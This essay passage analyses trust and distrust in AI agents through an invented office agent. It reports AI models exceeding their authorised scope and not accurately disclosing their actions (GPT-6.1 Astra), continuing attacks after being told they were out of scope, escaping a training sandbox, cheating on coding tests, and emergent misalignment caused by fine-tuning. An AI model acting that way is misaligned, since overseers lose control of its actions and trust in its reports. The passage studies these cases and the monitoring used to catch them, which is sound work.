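GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a current example of authority that differs by domain. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. But OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access later for defensive work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue, which also gives it a commercial reason to widen access.

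The office agent is not allowed to make payments because it might handle them badly. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions because the model is so good at them. In Mayer and colleagues' model, greater ability is a reason for more trust, but here it is also a reason for caution. Someone who defends a single scale of trust and distrust for each domain can reply that defending a system and attacking one are different domains. This is fair, but the two require much the same skills and often differ only in who is asking and why.

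The restriction could therefore concern the model, its users or both. OpenAI warns that malicious people might use Astra for attacks and that the model might take unauthorised actions by itself. Limiting the strongest functions to testers mainly addresses the first danger. Most other customers have done nothing to earn distrust, but OpenAI can't tell which few of them are attackers. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk, which is closer to distrust of particular users.

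Other safeguards concern the model. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools, which would make little sense if customers were the only worry. Because the limits as a whole address both concerns, OpenAI would need evidence about both the customers and the model to relax them. Checking a customer's identity and purpose can show that she is a genuine defender, but not what the model might do while working for her.

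### Whether a fault stays in its domain

Giving an AI system authority in only some domains works best if a fault in one kind of work does not affect the others. One dishonest act by an employee can make a manager doubt the employee's other work, because it seems to reveal the employee's values. In language models, the bad behaviour itself can spread from one kind of work to others.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the examples as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer containing security weaknesses. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Training on secure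 code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The teaching examples suggest that the effect depends partly on the apparent reason for the insecure code.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. The researchers also found patterns of internal activity that they linked to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned,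 and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This suggests the training changed something more general than the models' knowledge of cars.

How far a fault spreads depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight openly available models on each of 13 faulty datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test items from the same domain as the training. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate after it, their score is

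(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because that is half of the way from 20% to 100%. The average score was 0.565 for the most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, and 0.001 for the least affected, Qwen3.8-27B. Larger models were not clearly safer. Training the models on the same prompts with good answers gave scores close to zero.

Both extreme results may be partly artefacts. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general capability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost skill. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the training method left much of the model unchanged. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and other AI models judged the answers.

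Averages can also hide a problem. Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception. Deception was already common in these tests before the training, so the rise in percentage points was smaller than 0.425 suggests. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions most researchers use, yet the score for discrimination was 0.18. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however, reports a decline on those eight questions in four larger models, including GPT-4.1, after similar training.

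A reasonable objection is that no firm would train an agent on bad examples alone. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and others, who argue that such narrow training is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed in ordinary chat data, and only one of its six faulty models showed significant misalignment on unrelated questions, at about 18%.

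Adding harmless data to a model's training may hide a fault without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the others were safe. When one recipe in five was poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, again with one bad example in five.

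| Model trained on 20% insecure code | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, same questions with a request for code-style formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |

Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples became misaligned when questions contained cues from that training, an effect the original study had missed.

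Retraining has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues still found some misalignment after 10,000 examples when questions resembled the coding tasks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on bad financial advice. The model seemed to recover after about 40 good examples and then resisted further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that weak datasets and vague concepts have led researchers in this field to read too much into what models do.

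For the office agent, this is a reason to be more careful about training than about everyday mistakes. If the supplier fine-tunes the agent on the firm's old files, and these include some backdated invoices, the agent might become dishonest in other work, perhaps only when a document looks like an invoice. The manager should retest its payment proposals after any such training, using the firm's own forms. But if the agent sometimes puts a letter in the wrong folder, these experiments give him little reason to think it would steal, because the researchers introduced the faults deliberately and an ordinary mistake may only reflect a lack of skill.

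Faults can also arise without bad examples. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, rewarded a model for passing coding tests and gave it hints about how to cheat on them. The model became more misaligned on other tests only in the runs where it learned to cheat. An agent rewarded for the number of invoices it clears might likewise learn to cheat and become misaligned in other tasks too.

### Whether the system keeps to its limits

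The manager can keep the agent out of the personnel records by instructing it not to open them or by not giving it a login. An instruction works only if the agent obeys it, so a manager who relies on instructions has to trust the agent in the domains where he has withheld authority.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authority and did not always accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

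According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks without stopping early, but it could carry on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. Persistence is useful when an office agent can't open a spreadsheet, but it may also lead the agent to look for another way to pay when the manager hasn't approved a payment.

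The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI did release, is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems, outside the task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But Astra did worse than Sol in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It completed unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some tests Astra kept attacking after the institute had told it that anything not listed was out of scope, sometimes on the grounds that nothing had explicitly forbidden the action.

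The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation, so the rates don't show how often it would do this for a customer. But the two sets of results show that an agent's good record of respecting one limit is weak evidence that it will respect another. Keeping within limits may vary by domain, so a manager shouldn't assume that an agent which never deletes files without permission will also wait for permission to pay.

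Technical barriers are safer than instructions, though they can fail too. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train offline, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The firm could keep personnel records on a system that the agent can't reach and set an alarm for any attempt to access it, but it would need someone ready to respond.

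### What a second dimension adds

One scale per domain describes all these permissions well: no authority, authority to propose, authority up to a spending limit, and full authority. This fits the definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable almost exactly. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an agent could carry separate credentials for particular skills instead of a single reputation score, which is close to what Schoorman, Mayer and Davis would recommend. Separate credentials would also stop an agent from earning authority over payments by filing letters correctly.

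Distrust becomes useful when the manager considers giving the agent more authority, because the evidence he needs depends on why he withheld it.

| Authority withheld | Evidence needed after low trust | Evidence needed after distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | The agent marks files for deletion, and its choices match the manager's | It now keeps the kinds of file it wrongly deleted before |
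| Making payments | A run of correct proposals | It rejects forged invoices and waits when approval is missing |
| Opening personnel records | A task that needs them, and a trial with invented records | It no longer discloses private details when a letter invites it to |

Reducing distrust can take far more evidence than overcoming low trust. If a proportion *p* of the agent's proposals are faulty, the chance of *n* faultless proposals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *n* is 3/*p*. About 60 correct proposals in a row are therefore good evidence that the agent is right at least 95% of the time, which may be enough to overcome low trust. To show that harmful payments are rarer than one in 1,000, the manager would need about 3,000 proposals in a row without one.

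A targeted test is quicker. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, 3,000 ordinary invoices would include only about three forgeries. If the manager instead plants 60 forged invoices and the agent rejects them all, he has good evidence that it would accept fewer than 5% of such forgeries, and so would pay a forged invoice less than once in 20,000 invoices. The result covers only forgeries like the ones he planted, and it assumes the agent does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

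A single scale with a neutral middle can also distinguish an untested agent from one that the manager expects to do harm. It works less well for an agent like GPT-6.1 Astra, which became both more useful and more likely to overstep. If these changes cancelled out, the agent's position on the scale would stay the same, even though it was now more capable and needed firmer barriers.

One score for a task is not enough when an agent pays a supplier on time by bypassing the approval step. A critic could use one scale for finishing tasks and another for staying within limits, but here the agent finished the task by breaking a limit. The manager is in the same position as the journalist who can't get the minister's knowledge without his slant.

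The manager also has to know what kind of fault he faces. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when nobody can see how agents carry out their tasks, it is hard to distinguish incompetence from malice. Suppose the office agent proposes paying a forged invoice. If its log shows that it never compared the bank details with the supplier's record, the software vendor may be able to add that step. If the log shows that it found the mismatch but reported that the details were correct, the manager should also doubt its reports on other work. Without a log, he can't tell which happened, even after another 60 correct proposals.

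## Overseeing AI work by heavy verification

The office agent's log is useful because a manager can't tell from a correct payment proposal how the agent arrived at it. A manager can also run tests on an agent's work, have people review it or, in a few fields, have a computer check a proof that it is correct. These methods catch different faults, so how much he still has to trust the agent depends on which ones he can use.

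### What each kind of check can find

Suppose an agent writes a payroll program for the firm. A test runs the program on an invented employee whose tax the firm already knows, and compares the program's answer with the known one. Tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. If nobody thought of an employee who leaves mid-month, the program could pass every test and still overpay her.

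A human reviewer reads the code itself and might notice that it doesn't take a leaving date as input, or that it does something nobody requested, such as emailing payslips to an outside address. But reviewers are slow and miss things when tired.

A formal proof covers every case. It could establish, for instance, that a payroll program never deducts more than an employee earned, whatever her salary. But someone first has to state the requirement exactly, and nobody can state exactly what makes a letter to a client tactful.

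A record of the agent's actions shows how it did the work. The payroll program might be faultless even if, while writing it, the agent opened files it had no permission to read. The record is only useful if the agent can't alter it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI therefore recommends tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, such as accounts that allow data to be written only once.

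### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

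A reader needs almost no trust in an AI model to rely on a Lean proof it wrote. Someone who thought the model careless or dishonest could run the proof through Lean and get the same result as someone who trusted it. Both would still depend on the Lean software and on whoever translated the problem into Lean. Suppose the problem is to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator's definition of "prime" mistakenly included every odd number, the proof would be trivial, because any even number *n* equals 1 + (*n* − 1). Lean would accept the proof, but it would show nothing about real primes. A person therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

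OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and an error came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of news items, reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend suspects that people will find more errors. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a blog post.

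Even rare convincing errors can matter because the model attempted so many problems. Suppose it found correct proofs for 300 of 4,000 problems, and wrong but convincing proofs for 1% of the other 3,700. Then 37 of the 337 convincing proofs, or about 11%, would be wrong. Lean would reject all 37, while human experts might need months to check each major result.

Lean can't check whether a result is new, or whether its author has credited other people. In August OpenAI had released ten earlier results, described in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and formalised the proofs in Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A correct proof may also be nearly useless to other mathematicians. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)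 describes a senior colleague of the writer who looked up one of his favourite problems among the October manuscripts and found the paper so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

Checking can nearly replace trust in the correctness of mathematical work, but it can't do this for much other work. If the office agent advises the firm to open a branch in the next town, the manager can check the rent and the arithmetic, but he won't know for years whether the advice was good. If he rejects it, he may never know. He has to rely on what he expects of the agent's judgement, and on the agent not having left out anything important.

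### Code review under pressure

Software falls between these cases, because tests and reviewers can find many faults in code but seldom prove that none remain. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

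The share of pull requests the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed roughly flat. Review changed much more, because the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
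| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't account for the growth in pull requests. For every 100 before, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment from a human also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work while covering a smaller share of the code.

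The flat revert rate is somewhat reassuring, and He and colleagues take it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But engineers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, which for a subtle payroll error might not happen until the end of the tax year. Even then, they often write a further fix instead. He and colleagues looked for such fixes and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers accept that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

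It is unclear whether the reviewers came to trust the AI's code. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests as before without writing anything, while the number he commented on stayed at about three a month. He may have trusted the code, or he may have been hurrying through a long queue. AI-written pull requests also received about 9% more comments than others of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, which suggests that reviewers had not simply stopped worrying about them. The company became more dependent on code that nobody had read closely, but this could have happened without any change in what its reviewers expected of the AI.

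### Where to spend scarce review

Faults can build up quickly when output grows faster than review. In an invented example, a team produces 100 changes a month, of which 5% are faulty. It reviews them all and catches 80% of the faults, so one of the five gets through. With AI the team produces 200 changes, still 5% faulty, but can review only 100. The reviewers again miss one fault in the half they read, and all five in the other half get through. Output has doubled, but six faults now get through each month instead of one.

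If *N* is the number of changes, *K* the number the team can review, *f* the share that are faulty and *e* the share of faults that a review catches, the number remaining is

*f*(*N* − *eK*), when *N* is at least *K*.

To get back to one fault without more review, the team would need to cut *f* from 5% to about 0.8%. An AI tool as reliable as the people it replaces would therefore not be reliable enough. The reviewers could instead skim all 200 changes. This would catch more faults than reading half the changes carefully if skimming finds more than 40% of the faults.

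The team can do better by considering what each fault would cost. Suppose the 200 changes fall into three domains.

| Kind of change | Number | Chance of a fault | Loss from a fault | Average loss that one review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of internal reports | 100 | 6% | £50 | £2.40 |
| Customer website | 60 | 5% | £1,000 | £40 |
| Payments | 40 | 2.5% | £50,000 | £1,000 |

If the team uses its 100 reviews where faults are most common, it will read only the report layouts, leaving an average of 5.2 faults and a loss of £53,060. If it instead ranks the domains by how much money a review would save, it will read every payment and website change and none of the layouts. That leaves 6.8 faults but a loss of only £10,900. The better policy reviews most heavily where the AI makes the fewest mistakes. Because it lets more faults through, a team that reported only its number of faults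 would seem to have got worse after switching to it.

Even a second review of a payment change would prevent £200 of loss on average, five times as much as the first review of a website change. This assumes the second reviewer catches 80% of what the first one missed. If both tend to overlook the same faults, the second review could prevent almost no loss.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of scientific papers by people and by AI, and its results suggest caution about having AI systems check each other. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Reviewers who find the same faults probably also miss many of the same ones. But 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. Adding an AI reviewer may therefore help a firm with one human reviewer more than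 a firm that already has two AI reviewers.

### Approving more and interrupting more

People who use a coding agent can supervise it while it works, as well as review the finished code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how users supervise agents during the work in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. The study draws on millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval.

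According to Blockchain News, new users chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had used the agent for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it stops.)

Trust and vigilance appeared to rise together, which resembles the fourth cell of the 1998 model, high trust with high distrust. However, people who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing. Once they switch to automatic approval, interrupting is their main remaining way to stop it.

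That switch alone could account for the figures. Suppose that all users, new or experienced, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions one by one and 21% when approval is automatic. If new users spend 20% of their turns in automatic mode, they interrupt

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% of turns.

If experienced users spend 40% of their turns that way, they interrupt 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9% of turns. Nobody in this example has become more watchful, because everyone interrupts at the same rate within each mode. To find out whether real users became more watchful, we would need their interruption rates for each mode separately.

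The rise in automatic approval is also uncertain evidence of trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) suggests a "steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may have changed the default settings because they preferred more independence. Experienced users may also be giving the agent different work, since *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* (Digital Watch Observatory) describes them as interrupting more during complex tasks. And people who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the agent enough to keep using it.

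People who approve each action are not necessarily supervising closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved refusal. If 3% did, users may be judging perfectly, but if 10% did, they are approving most of the requests they should refuse. Anthropic thinks most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

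Anthropic says its agent's auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking for approval each time, did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic sells the agent, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but the claim is plausible. A user who reads ten important actions carefully may catch more than one who clicks "approve" 300 times. The first user also learns more about what the agent does when left alone, and is less likely to credit his own monitoring for its good work, as the supervisors in Strickland's experiment apparently did.

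So the study shows at most that people can give an agent more freedom and still monitor it, much as trusting employees at the English councils could also feel vigilant. It doesn't establish that anyone combined high trust with high distrust.

### Safety cases for training

AI developers have to supervise models before anyone has used them much. This is especially difficult during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, because the model's behaviour keeps changing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models.

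The document would ideally be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Makers of other dangerous technologies already write safety cases. OpenAI treats them as a goal, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

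The Indian Express describes three main parts of OpenAI's guidelines:

- Alignment training aims to make the model act as its developers intend. For example, developers should avoid rewarding it for cheating on a task, and should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- Containment limits what the model can reach. Developers should run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and repeatedly attack the sandbox themselves to find gaps.
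- Monitoring looks for bad actions while they are happening. A serious alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run.

Alignment training gives the developer a reason to expect good conduct, and containment and monitoring limit the damage if that expectation is wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model will attempt something harmful during a run, a 10% chance that containment won't stop the attempt, and a 20% chance that monitoring won't catch it in time. If the three are independent, the chance of harm is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.1%.

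A developer with a much worse opinion of its model, who put the chance of a harmful attempt at 50%, would reach the same 0.1% risk if containment failed only 1% of the time. Readers therefore can't tell from the overall risk how far the developer trusts the model, just as they can't tell from a list of permissions why a manager withheld them. The calculation also holds only if the protections fail independently. If one badly configured network disabled monitoring whenever it weakened containment, the risk in the first example would be 0.5%, five times as high.

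In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access. Good conduct under observation is weaker evidence of alignment if a system can tell it is being tested.

This looks mostly like ordinary caution rather than high trust combined with high distrust. OpenAI says it restricts models in training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, which describes low trust and high stakes rather than a confident expectation of harm. When OpenAI had stronger evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority, it held the model back instead of releasing it with extra precautions.

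Cheating in training is a better candidate for distrust, because developers have seen it often. Suppose a model solves 98% of its tasks honestly and cheats on the other 2%. Over 500 tasks, the developer can be confident that most of the work will be honest and almost certain that the model will cheat at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰ is more than 99.99%). Both expectations concern the same domain, and they are compatible because they concern a long series of acts rather than a single one. This fits the wording of the two-dimension model, but a critic can describe both expectations with one number, the 2% cheating rate.

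OpenAI's rule for serious alerts comes closer to treating a model with distrust. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive a warning that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a presumption in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. An alert changes the default from letting the model work to stopping it, even if nobody is yet confident that the model did anything wrong. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, whether or not it finds a violation.
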